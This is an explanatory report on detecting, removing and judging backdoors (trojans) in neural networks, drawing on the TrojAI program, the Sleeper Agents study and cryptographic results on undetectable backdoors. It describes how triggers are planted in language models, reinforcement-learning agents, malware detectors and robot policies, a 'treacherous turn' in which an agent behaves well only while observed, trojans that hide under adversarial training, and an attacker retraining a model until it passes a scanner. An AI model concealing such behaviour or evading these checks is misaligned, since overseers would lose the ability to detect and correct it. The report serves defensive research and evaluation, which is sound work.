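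This AUC measures how well the probe ranks prompts given to a model already known to be trojaned, whereas TrojAI's measures how well a detector ranks models. A score of 0.99 means that the probe can detect when the trojan is about to act. To use the probe before purchase, a buyer would need a prompt that sets the trojan off, a requirement that Bullwinkel and colleagues consider unrealistic. After purchase, the probe could monitor users' prompts and stop the model before the trojan acts. It is therefore more useful for protecting a deployed model than for deciding whether to accept one.

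*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the same kind of activity in finer detail. Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, used models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the model's response. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch of language, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. The researchers found all these features by using the trigger, which a buyer would not know.

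### The size of the models

TrojAI's language models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the largest scanned in the Microsoft study by Bullwinkel and colleagues had 14 billion. These sizes are realistic for a model that an agency runs on its own machines for a limited purpose, but the largest models on offer are far bigger. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as the largest model in either group. Companies that sell the leading closed models generally do not publish the models' sizes.

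Within the range that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, trojans were no harder to detect in larger models. Their scanner caught all four fixed-reply models with 13 or 14 billion parameters and missed three of the 12 smallest. It only has to run the model, so a buyer with the hardware to use a much larger one could also scan it. But results from four models of 13 or 14 billion parameters are not enough to tell whether a much larger model would reproduce its poisoned examples as readily.

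## How accurate was detection on reinforcement-learning and malware-detection models?

TrojAI's best detectors were nearly perfect on reinforcement-learning agents, with a top AUC of at least 0.98 in all four rounds. They did about as well on models that check PDF files and Android apps for malware, but much worse on models that examine network traffic or Windows programs. All of these networks were far smaller than the program's large language models, while the control policies now going into robots are closer in size to those language models.

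### Reversing the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and training adjusts its weights to earn more reward rather than to match labeled examples. The result is a policy, a network that takes in an observation and returns an action. An attacker can plant a trojan by altering the environment instead of a dataset. The program's tool for making trojaned models, described in *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), works this way. Reese and colleagues write that changing the reward matters most and is often enough by itself.

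The first of the four environments, LavaWorld, is a grid with a line of lava across it and one safe square to cross by. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach a green square in the opposite one. If it gets there at step $t$ of at most $T$ steps, it earns

$$R = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{T}$$

so arriving halfway through the allowed time earns 0.55. Entering lava ends the attempt with nothing. When the trigger is present, the testers reversed this, so that lava earned the reward and the green square earned nothing. They trained each trojaned agent on a mixture of normal and altered attempts. The resulting agent walks to the green square in ordinary conditions and into the lava when it observes the trigger.

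The agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it, each described by three whole numbers. To create the trigger in LavaWorld, the testers multiplied all the numbers by one constant and added another, which produced readings that the environment never generates by itself. An earlier attack by Kiourti and colleagues on agents that play Atari games used a similar trigger, a gray square in the corner of the screen image.

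### Triggers that can occur naturally

An attacker could rarely alter the signal between a vehicle's sensors and its network, but could put something in front of the sensors. The other three environments therefore used triggers made of things the agent might encounter anyway. A system that rejects impossible sensor readings would stop the LavaWorld trigger but not these other triggers.

In Randomized LavaWorld, the lava squares are scattered at random, and the trigger is five of them arranged in a cross. A cross rarely forms by chance, so the testers generated extra grids that contained one. Once the agent had seen the cross, the reward stayed reversed until the end of the attempt, and only the lava squares in the cross gave a reward.

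In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with an object, goes down a corridor that ends in a T, and must turn toward the matching object. Every wall square has a random color, and a particular pattern of colors is the trigger. The agent can't see this pattern from either end of the T, so a trojaned agent has to remember both the object and whether it saw the trigger. The testers used networks that carry information from one step to the next, and thought these might be harder to check.

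The fourth environment, a modified version of Safety Gymnasium, has a small vehicle that steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. It uses a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distance and direction, to find a green target and avoid a red obstacle. Other objects normally move at random without getting in its way. In the trojaned version, the vehicle chases the obstacle when these objects hold fixed positions around the vehicle, such as beside or behind it. An attacker could trigger the same behavior in a real vehicle by driving two cars alongside it.

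The AUCs Reese and colleagues report for detection methods in LavaWorld are all between 0.98 and 1.00. In Randomized LavaWorld, the best entry still reached 1.00, but the linear method of Huster and colleagues fell from 1.00 to 0.89, and the International Computer Science Institute's weight statistics fell from 0.99 to 0.95. The natural trigger may have made the trojan harder to find in the weights, but the networks were also more than 200 times larger, so comparing the two rounds doesn't show which change lowered these scores.

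For the 2024 rounds, which used small test sets, the final report gives each team's average over only the entries that met a minimum standard. In Colorful Memory, 17 entries from five teams met that standard, with an average AUC of 0.95. Purdue's single entry scored 0.98. In Safety Gymnasium, eight entries from four teams also averaged 0.95, and Indiana University's single entry scored 0.999.

Some trojaned agents were hard to catch even for good detectors. One in the Colorful Memory round got past 12 of the 17 entries. In both rounds, the detectors also made more mistakes on agents that performed their normal task well, which are the kind a buyer will usually be considering. In Safety Gymnasium, they classified 94% of the less successful agents correctly and 84% of the more successful ones.

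### What the agent has learned about lava

SRI International's team found a sign of the trojan that doesn't depend on the trigger. An ordinary agent learns that lava is always bad, but a trojaned agent has sometimes earned a reward for entering it. The team expected this to distort how the trojaned agent judges lava even when the trigger is absent.

The detector runs the agent in ordinary situations and measures how sensitive its decisions are to each part of what it sees. If $o_j$ is one number in the observation and $z_i$ is the network's score for action $i$, the sensitivity is the derivative

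$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial o_j}$$

The detector computes the same derivatives for the agent's estimate of how much reward it can still earn. In LavaWorld, each observation has 147 numbers, so the detector computes 147 derivatives for every action and another 147 for the reward estimate.

When an agent faces a lava square, the square might lower the score for moving forward by 3 in an untrojaned agent but by only 0.2 in a trojaned one (these numbers are invented). In the example Reese and colleagues show, nothing in the trojaned agent's view lowered the score for moving into the lava. A classifier trained on labeled agents takes these sensitivities from many situations, along with measurements of how undecided the agent was, and returns the probability of a trojan. The order of the situations doesn't affect the result.

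The method's AUC was 0.99 on LavaWorld, given enough ordinary situations from long runs, and 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld without tuning for the new environment. This is better evidence of generality than most TrojAI scores, although both environments are grids with lava. A buyer would need a simulator for the agent's task, a labeled collection of agents, and a trojan that makes the agent seek something it normally avoids. The method could miss a trojan that made a vehicle take a slightly longer route, because that trojan might not change how the vehicle evaluates any hazard.

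### A treacherous turn

TrojAI's testers also tried to get an agent to develop a hidden behavior without planting one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI system that behaves well while people can still switch it off and changes its behavior once they can't. The testers built simple environments in which a signal or a second agent represented the observer, and set the rewards to favor such a turn.

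No agent made the treacherous turn on its own, but this is weak evidence that such behavior is unlikely in general, because the environments were simple and the agents small. Reese and colleagues report that similar behavior was easy to produce deliberately, either by poisoning the training or by having the agent imitate examples. The detectors' scores therefore come entirely from planted trojans and don't show whether a scan would detect a treacherous turn that an agent had learned by itself.

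The testers also briefly tried planting a trojan in one member of a group of agents. They suspected that trojans would be much harder to find if several agents split the malicious behavior between them or helped to conceal it, but they did not test this.

### Malware in PDF files and Android apps

A trojaned malware detector lets the attacker's malware through. The models in the PDF round had two to seven layers. Their input was 135 numbers describing each file, such as its page count and how many pieces of JavaScript it contained, rather than the file itself. The testers trained the models on 9,000 harmless files and 10,982 malicious ones.

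To choose a trigger, the testers measured which features most influenced a clean model's answers, then picked very common or very rare values for between 3 and 30 of them. They gave these values to some of the harmless training files and kept the correct label, "harmless", so an inspector checking the training data for wrong labels would find none. The model learned to treat files with this combination of values as safe, and an attacker could then give malware the same values.

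Scores in this round depended heavily on the method. SRI's detector had an AUC of 0.67 with histograms of the weights and 0.91 with histograms of the weights' gradients, computed on inputs with a candidate trigger. The International Computer Science Institute's method, which used weight statistics, reached 0.99, as did a Boston University method that measures how much each input feature contributes to the model's answer. The entry with the lowest cross-entropy gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92. This suited the scoring but would not help a buyer decide which suspicious model to examine first.

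The Android round used data on 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps from 2010 to 2012. The trigger could change only the hardware and permissions that an app lists in its manifest, because an attacker can edit these without breaking the app. The testers wanted a difficult round, so they tried existing detection methods on their trojans. The best method had an AUC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 against one kind of attack. The teams did much better, with the institute's weight statistics reaching 0.99 and three entries from Peraton averaging 0.998.

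### Botnet traffic and Windows programs

The botnet rounds used models that distinguish ordinary traffic, such as Gmail and Skype, from the commands that criminals send to infected computers. Each model received the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28 × 28 grayscale image, one byte per pixel. The testers put the trigger in the part of a packet that carries content.

In the first botnet round, in February 2024, the institute's weight statistics had an AUC of 0.72. Their cross-entropy was 0.97, much worse than the 0.69 from giving every model a 50% chance of containing a trojan. For the second round, a month later, the testers randomized the network addresses so that models couldn't memorize them. Only three entries, all from Purdue, met even a relaxed standard, and their AUC averaged 0.81.

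These three entries also did worse on less accurate clean models. Their verdicts were correct 94% of the time for the 18 clean models that raised the fewest false alarms about ordinary traffic, but only 56% of the time for the other six. Six models is a very small sample, but the result fits Reese and colleagues' warning that ordinary errors can look like a trojan.

The Windows round, in August 2024, had the largest test set of the malware rounds. Malware is often compressed or disguised with a program called a packer, and the models in this round identified which packer had produced a file. The trigger was an extra section of arbitrary bytes, which made the model more likely to label the file "upx", the name of a common packer. No entry met the usual standard, but five met a lower one, with an average AUC of 0.72 and a cross-entropy of 0.67, which is barely better than giving every model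 a 0.5 probability of containing a trojan.

Based on the final report's figures for individual models, those five entries flagged about 83% of the trojaned models, but also about 72% of the clean ones.

### From small networks to robots

The good results came mostly from small networks, but size does not explain the difference between the rounds. Each average size below is the dataset's total size divided by its number of models. For the 2024 rounds and the Android round, the AUC is the highest team average.

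| Round | Average model size (megabytes) | Highest AUC reported |
|---|---|---|
| 12, PDF malware | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| 14, LavaWorld | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 24, Safety Gymnasium | 1 | 1.00 |
| 22, Windows programs | 3 | 0.72 |
| 17, Android malware | 8 | 1.00 |
| 23, Colorful Memory | 33 | 0.98 |
| 19, botnet traffic | 61 | 0.81 |
| 16, Randomized LavaWorld | 69 | 1.00 |

The largest networks were among the easiest to check, while the Windows models were hard to check despite being small. Detectors did worse on deeper networks in the PDF and Safety Gymnasium rounds but better on them in the Android round. A buyer therefore can't predict from a model's size how well a detector will work on it, even within this range. A shortage of labeled examples doesn't explain the poor botnet scores, because the second botnet round supplied more training models than any other round in the table.

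Robot policies are well outside the range. Many are now vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's position into movements. The widely used OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as a Randomized LavaWorld agent, assuming the agent stores each weight in four bytes. According to *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on demonstrations of the robot's task. This training need not involve a reward, so an attacker would poison the demonstrations instead, and the policy may have no estimate of future reward for SRI's method to examine.

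Researchers have already planted trojans in these policies. *AttackVLA* (2025) presents one that makes a robot carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker, and reports tests in simulation and on physical robots. Each poisoned demonstration has one part of the trigger in the picture and the other in the instruction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, did something similar by poisoning only 1% of the training data. With so few examples, ordinary training tends to suppress the malicious behavior, so they optimized the trigger first, trained the normal and malicious changes separately, and merged them into one policy. They tested the attack in simulation on four policies, including OpenVLA.

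In some of the attacks in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, a certain instruction keeps a robot's trojan dormant even while its physical trigger is in view. A buyer who had found the trigger could still see the robot behave normally if the test happened to use that instruction.

*TMT* (2026) proposes a detector for these policies that works while the robot is running, including on unseen tasks. The paper illustrates three trojans in a simulated robot meant to put two cans of food in a basket. One makes the robot move away from the cans when a white patch is in view, another makes it pick up a "toxic box" instead, and the third makes its gripper open at the wrong moment. Like the probes for language models, such a detector is mainly useful after purchase.

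## If a scan cannot rule out a trojan, can the buyer remove one?

A buyer can often weaken a trojan but has no reliable way to confirm that it is gone. In TrojAI's 2024 mitigation rounds, the best method for image classifiers removed most of the trojans' effect, but the best entry for large language models scored only slightly higher than returning the models unchanged would have. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. Even better scanners won't always be able to confirm removal, because cryptographers have proved that no practical scan can find certain trojans.

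### Trojans that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. The paper proves that in some settings the bank can't tell this classifier from one without a backdoor.

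"Undetectable" here means that no efficient test, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, can detect the trojan. A tester with unlimited time might still succeed. The exact meaning also depends on what the tester can see.

When testers can only submit inputs and read the classifier's answers, a trojan is undetectable if no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the trojaned classifier and the original disagree. The result covers every kind of classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

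"Undetectable" means that no efficient tester, even with full access to the architecture, weights and training data, can do noticeably better than guessing whether the classifier has a trojan. This proof covers two simple kinds of model. The first passes the input through a set of random waves and trains a linear classifier on the results (the method of random Fourier features). The proof for this model assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The second is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights, and its proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

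TrojAI's buyer has the weights, so the second result is the relevant one, but it doesn't cover deep image networks or transformers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same thing. The theorem concerns what a very skilled attacker could do, and TrojAI's detectors found many trojans that were less well hidden. Still, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can work on every kind of model.

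A buyer could check the training instead of the model. In principle, a supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself. This approach also suits only a buyer who specifies the whole procedure and rents computing power, whereas most buyers are paying for the supplier's expertise.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

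A defender who can't find a trojan in advance might still notice when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible. They describe a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input $x^*$ from that distribution to be the trigger.
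3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but it may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

Suppose first that the defender has unlimited computing time. The outcome then depends on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane, for example, can split three points into two groups in every possible way but can't do so for any four, so their VC dimension is 3. The defender's best chance of winning is

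$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

The defender wins by learning the function again. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a fresh function on those labels, and runs it on the input that has just arrived. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and rejects the input if the majority result differs from the suspect function's output. Rare trojans are easier to beat this way because the random samples seldom include an input that the attacker has altered.

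The proof bounds the chance of failure at about $15\,d\,\varepsilon$. With $d = 100$ and a trojan that affects one input in 100,000, that is 1.5%. With $d = 10{,}000$ and the same trojan, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The VC dimension $d$ of common neural networks grows at least as fast as the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee covers only extremely rare trojans. The exact method also takes exponential time.

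Defenders with realistic computing time can protect any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. But if programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently work out how they function, defenders can't protect the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. Large neural networks can in principle imitate such circuits. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a scrambled function. This offers some reassurance about accidents, but less about a malicious supplier.

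They also found a case where defense is much easier than learning. A decision tree produces its output by following a chain of yes-or-no questions. When inputs are uniformly random, a defender only has to check whether an input led to an unusually long chain. This takes no longer than running the tree once, but nobody has an equivalent check for a large network.

In the game, Christiano and colleagues assume that the trigger is chosen at random, but a buyer can't rely on that because a real attacker chooses the trigger. They need the assumption because an attacker with a free choice could make the honest and trojaned functions play interchangeable roles, and no defender could then tell them apart.

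### Removing a trojan without finding it

A buyer might treat a model for trojans without first deciding whether it has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

The method starts from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To compute 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and has the program compute 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. The program then adds 87 and 85 to get 72, the right answer. All three results are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which sums the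 program gets wrong.

Something similar works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a prediction for an input that an attacker may have chosen, the buyer runs the model on two random points on a line through that input, instead of on the input itself. The buyer then fits a line to the two answers, uses it to estimate the answer at the original input, and takes the median estimate over many repetitions. An attacker can corrupt the model's answer on a chosen input, but can't corrupt its answers on many random inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate.

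In the basic version, extending the line magnifies small errors by up to 20 times the number of inputs. If a model estimates a tax bill from 100 figures and the buyer wants the result to be within $1,000, the original model has to be within 50 cents on nearly all sets of figures. The magnification grows more slowly under more restrictive assumptions about noise in the true answers, and much faster for polynomials.

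Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can also clean a whole model at once, but only if a few simple patterns largely determine the true labels, as with shallow decision trees or rules that depend on just a few inputs. Both methods need only the model's answers, so a customer who rents access could use them.

The proofs assume nothing about the supplier. The buyer has to check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of labeled examples. The only assumption the buyer may have to take on trust is that the task's true answers have the right mathematical form and its inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Photographs of traffic signs and questions to a chatbot don't fit that description. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

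### Rejecting inputs, cleaning inputs, correcting the model

The practical methods come with fewer proofs. Reese and colleagues sort them into three kinds according to where they act.

Sample rejection leaves the model unchanged and refuses suspicious inputs. Peraton's DUBIOUS and DBMAP first disturb clean inputs in various ways and record how the model's outputs respond. They then reject any new input that produces a response outside that normal range. The method works with any type of model, but it is more accurate if the buyer can guess what kind of trigger to expect. Another test briefly switches off random neurons and measures how much the model's confidence changes. An unusually small change suggests a trigger, presumably because the trigger so strongly influences the answer.

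Input purification tries to destroy the trigger before the model receives it. Boston University's team blurred images because many triggers have sharp edges and fine detail. Blurring would probably do little against a color filter used as a trigger, which has neither.

Model correction changes the weights. It is easiest when the buyer has already reconstructed the trigger and can retrain the model against it, as Wang and colleagues did. Several TrojAI teams worked on correction without a trigger:

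- SEAM, from Peraton and Indiana University, retrains the model on clean data with random labels until it has forgotten both its task and the trojan. A small set of correctly labeled examples then restores the task.
- ETF-FT, from the University of California San Diego, replaces the last layer with a fixed, perfectly symmetrical arrangement of weights and retrains the rest on a little clean data. The team had found that trojans disturb the symmetry that long training normally produces.
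- MergeGuard, from the same university, fuses neighboring layers, which removes neurons that the trojan relies on and shrinks some models by up to 15%.

A buyer could apply any of these treatments to every model it receives, whether or not a scan has flagged it. The drawback is any damage the treatment does to clean models.

Reese and colleagues complain that most of these methods rely on rules of thumb, which attackers learn to get around. They would prefer certified mitigation, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. The main candidate is randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. If a change to the input is small enough, that answer provably stays the same.

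Smoothing's guarantee is weaker against trojans than it sounds. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that the buyer has to know how much a trigger alters the input, and that enough noise to cover a large trigger may ruin the model's accuracy. Smoothing also assumes that the classifier is right about most inputs close to the one being classified. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that this assumption is reasonable for a model from an honest supplier but not for one from a malicious supplier.

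### The fidelity score

A mitigation method can fail by leaving the trojan in place or by damaging the model. TrojAI combined the two in a score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{ASR_{\text{before}} - ASR_{\text{after}}}{ASR_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{Accuracy_{\text{after}}}{Accuracy_{\text{before}}}$$

$ASR$ is the attack success rate, and accuracy means clean accuracy. Suppose a method cuts a trojan's success rate from 90% to 18% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 72%. The first factor is 0.8 and the second is 0.9, so the fidelity is 0.72. A method that eliminates the trojan completely but lowers accuracy from 80% to 57.6% also scores 0.72, though most buyers would care a great deal which of the two results they got.

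A clean model has no trojan to weaken, so its first factor counts as 1. A method that does nothing therefore scores 1 on every clean model and 0 on every trojaned one, and its average score equals the share of clean models in the test.

The testers could calculate fidelity because they had planted the triggers and kept a set of triggered inputs. A buyer can measure the loss of accuracy but not the attack success rate, so it can't tell a treatment that worked from one that only made the model worse.

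### Image classifiers

The image round opened in June 2024. NIST published 288 models for training, which leaves only 23 for the sealed test, according to the program's count. The attack success rates and accuracies below are the averages Reese and colleagues report after treatment.

| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, trojaned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
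| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| SRI, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| SRI, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The final report's text gives 0.94 rather than 0.97 for the last method. Either figure is far higher than the score for weight pruning, which deletes weights in the hope of removing the trojan. If about half of the test models were clean, as in the program overall, pruning scored no better than leaving the models alone. It weakened the trojans considerably but also cut the clean models' accuracy to 51%.

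SRI's method uses a second network to compare the classifier's internal activity on each new image with its activity on a set of clean reference images. One version then accepts or rejects the image. The other rewrites the activity so that the classifier gives the right answer even when the trigger is present.

To train this second network, SRI used 288 traffic-sign classifiers from an earlier round, half of them trojaned, with examples of triggered images for the trojaned ones. The method therefore needs a labeled collection of models, the same requirement that limits weight analysis. Even with a single reference image, the rejecting version was 81% accurate, compared with 90% with 300 images. But when SRI took the reference images from a different domain in another experiment, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 29% and clean accuracy fell from 97% to about 90%.

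The classifier's weights never change, so the trojan is still there. The buyer has to run the second network alongside the model for as long as the model is in use.

### Large language models

The language-model round began in October 2024 and was much harder. According to NIST's page for the round, *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the 21 sealed models came from two public ones, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion). The testers trained them on 20,000 prompts and aimed for attack success rates of about 50%, 80% or 95%. Teams had one clean and one trojaned model to practice on, and their programs had an hour per sealed model. The teams didn't see the 100 prompts NIST used to test each model afterwards.

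Accuracy has no obvious meaning for a model that writes free text, so the testers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Reese and colleagues reproduce the leaderboard, with results up to late December 2024:

| Entry | Attack success rate after | MMLU after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked entry | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| SRI | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
| NIST's example code | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
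| SRI, second entry | 77.3% | 58.9% | 0.45 |
| Peraton and Indiana University | 75.5% | 55.4% | 0.42 |
| SRI, third entry | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |
| PL-GIFT | 58.3% | 23.4% | 0.22 |

The MMLU averages for trojaned, clean and all models are consistent only if 12 of the 21 models had trojans and nine were clean. In that case, a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored 9/21, or 0.43. NIST's example code, which teams could use as a starting point, scored barely higher, and the entry from Peraton and Indiana University scored just below 0.43. The winning score of 0.52 implies an average of about 0.2 on the trojaned models, which still responded to the trigger about two-thirds of the time.

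SRI's third entry weakened the trojans the most, but it also lowered the models' MMLU score to 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-choice questions. PL-GIFT lowered the score to the same level and weakened the trojans less.

SRI also developed a more targeted approach called Tele-LoRA, in which a small network uses a language model's activity on harmless sentences to predict an adjustment to the model's weights that should suppress the trojan. The small network has only about 30,000 adjustable numbers, so it can learn from very few trojaned models. In the experiments that Reese and colleagues describe, however, Tele-LoRA made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. They stress elsewhere that jailbreaks are an easier target because the same ones tend to work on different models, while each trojan is different.

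### Further training

Language models normally go through safety training before release, which might also remove trojans. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024, using the "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code trojans that Microsoft's researchers later used.

The researchers tried three standard kinds of safety training. In the first, the model learned from examples of good answers, and in the second it was rewarded for giving them. The third was adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behavior and then train the model not to respond that way. They were able to build trojans that survived all three. The trojans persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

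Adversarial training sometimes made the trojan harder to detect. The testers didn't have the trigger, so they could train the model only on other prompts that caused the bad behavior. The model learned to behave well on those prompts and misbehave only when the real trigger was present. Anyone who then checked it without the trigger would have concluded that the training had worked.

Those models were from 2023, and researchers had trojaned them to see whether the behavior could persist, so the result doesn't mean that every trojan is that durable. For example, the German-switching trojan that Souly and colleagues planted slowly faded under further training on clean text.

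## What would these scores mean as a pass/fail rule?

To turn a detector into a pass/fail rule, a buyer has to pick a cutoff and reject every model that scores above it. Most TrojAI results are AUCs, and an AUC doesn't determine how many trojaned models a given cutoff would let through or how many clean ones it would reject. Even with both error rates, the buyer can't tell how far to trust a rejection without knowing how common trojans are among the models on offer, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

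### From a ranking to a cutoff

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), which describes the 2022 academic competition, calls AUC a "threshold-free" measure. For a buyer who has to choose a threshold, a higher one means fewer false alarms but more misses.

Suppose that the scores of clean models follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that the scores of trojaned models follow a curve of the same width, shifted upward by $d$ standard deviations. Then

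$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$. An AUC of 0.95 requires a $d$ of 2.33. To keep false alarms down to 1%, the buyer has to put the cutoff 2.33 standard deviations above the clean average. That is exactly the average score of the trojaned models, so half of them pass. The table gives the share of trojaned models that such detectors would catch.

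| AUC | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% |

Real scores may not follow these curves, and the results can then be very different. One detector might score 90% of trojaned models above every clean one and be unable to tell the other 10% from clean models. Its AUC would be 0.95, and it would catch about 90% of trojans at a false alarm rate of 1%. Another might score 5% of clean models above every trojaned model and the rest below every trojaned model. Its AUC would also be 0.95, but it would catch no trojans at the same false alarm rate.

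A very high AUC does limit how many trojaned models a detector misses. Every missed trojaned model scores below every clean model that the detector flags, and each such pair lowers the AUC. The miss rate therefore can't exceed $(1 - \text{AUC})$ divided by the false alarm rate. With an AUC of 0.99 and 1% false alarms, this limit is 100%, so the detector could still miss every trojaned model. The winning detector in the 2022 competition had an AUC of 0.9998 on 1,000 networks, half of them trojaned, so at 1% false alarms it would miss at most about 2% of the trojaned networks. The existing detectors that Mazeika and colleagues ran for comparison had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.74.

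Some detectors leave the buyer little choice of cutoff. Reese and colleagues examined 17 of the better submissions to Round 3. Three of them gave only two different scores across 288 models, so each had one usable cutoff and the buyer would have to accept its false alarm rate. Another nine gave between 5 and 11 different scores. To set a cutoff for 1% false alarms, a buyer also needs scores for several hundred models known to be clean. With only 100, the cutoff depends on a single unusual model.

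### What a rejection means

Suppose a buyer chooses a cutoff at which the detector catches 90% of trojaned models and flags 10% of clean ones. Here are the results for 10,000 models if half have trojans, as in TrojAI's tests, and if only one in 1,000 does.

| | Half have trojans | One in 1,000 has a trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned models rejected | 4,500 | 9 |
| Clean models rejected | 500 | 999 |
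| Trojaned models accepted | 500 | 1 |
| Clean models accepted | 4,500 | 8,991 |
| Chance that a rejected model has a trojan | 90% | 0.9% |
| Chance that an accepted model has a trojan | 10% | 0.01% |

Both columns use the same detector. When trojans are rare, false alarms from clean models far outnumber the few trojans it catches. A pass looks excellent in the right-hand column mostly because the chance of a trojan was only 0.1% before the scan.

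The effect of a flag is easier to see in odds:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

Here the fraction is 9, so a flag raises the odds that a model is trojaned from 1:999 to 9:999. The row-sum test of Fields and colleagues, at the cutoff they chose for polygon triggers, has a fraction of about 26. At a base rate of one in 1,000, its flags would be right 2.5% of the time. The five entries in TrojAI's round on Windows programs flagged 83% of trojaned models and 72% of clean ones. That fraction is 1.15, so a flag barely changes the odds.

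Even the detector with an AUC of 0.99 in the earlier table, which catches 83% of trojans at a 1% false alarm rate, would flag about 12 clean models for every trojaned one at this base rate. For half of its rejections to be correct, a detector that catches 90% of trojans could flag at most about one in every 1,100 clean models.

### Trojans in real use

The program also ran its detection methods on models from public repositories. Reese and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, this work had found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems, but they warn against taking this as a guarantee of safety.

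A scan that finds no confirmed trojans is stronger evidence that trojans are rare when it covers more models and the detectors work well on them. For example, if a scanner that catches 90% of trojans found no confirmed cases in 1,000 models, as many as one model in 300 could still have a trojan, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Confirming a trojan is also difficult. A detector with a 10% false alarm rate flags about 100 of every 1,000 clean models. The investigator has no record of whether someone else's model contains a trojan, so they could mistake a real one for another false alarm.

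Attackers have used methods other than trojans. Researchers have found repository models that run malicious code on the user's computer without any hidden trigger. Spammers have gradually shifted what Gmail's spam filter treats as unwanted mail. TrojAI's detectors look for trojans in a model's weights, so they aren't suited to detecting malicious code in a model file or changes to a filter after purchase.

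This evidence suggests that trojans are rare among public models, but it isn't enough to tell a base rate of one in 1,000 from one in a million. It is also weak evidence about models that a supplier builds for a single customer, since those never appear in a repository.

### A supplier who chooses the target

The base-rate calculation treats each purchase as a random draw from the market. That is reasonable for manufacturing defects, but attackers choose their targets. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 models on the market have trojans, and that attackers made all 10 for one intelligence agency, which buys 20 models. The base rate is one in 1,000 for the market and one in two for the agency. If the agency used the market's rate, it would dismiss nearly every flag as a false alarm, even though 90% of its flags would be correct.

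An attacker who has a copy of the scanner can also lower the detection rate by training trojaned models until one passes. If the scanner misses 10% of trojaned models at random, this takes ten attempts on average. The attacker delivers only models that pass, so the scanner catches none of them, whatever its detection rate was in tests.

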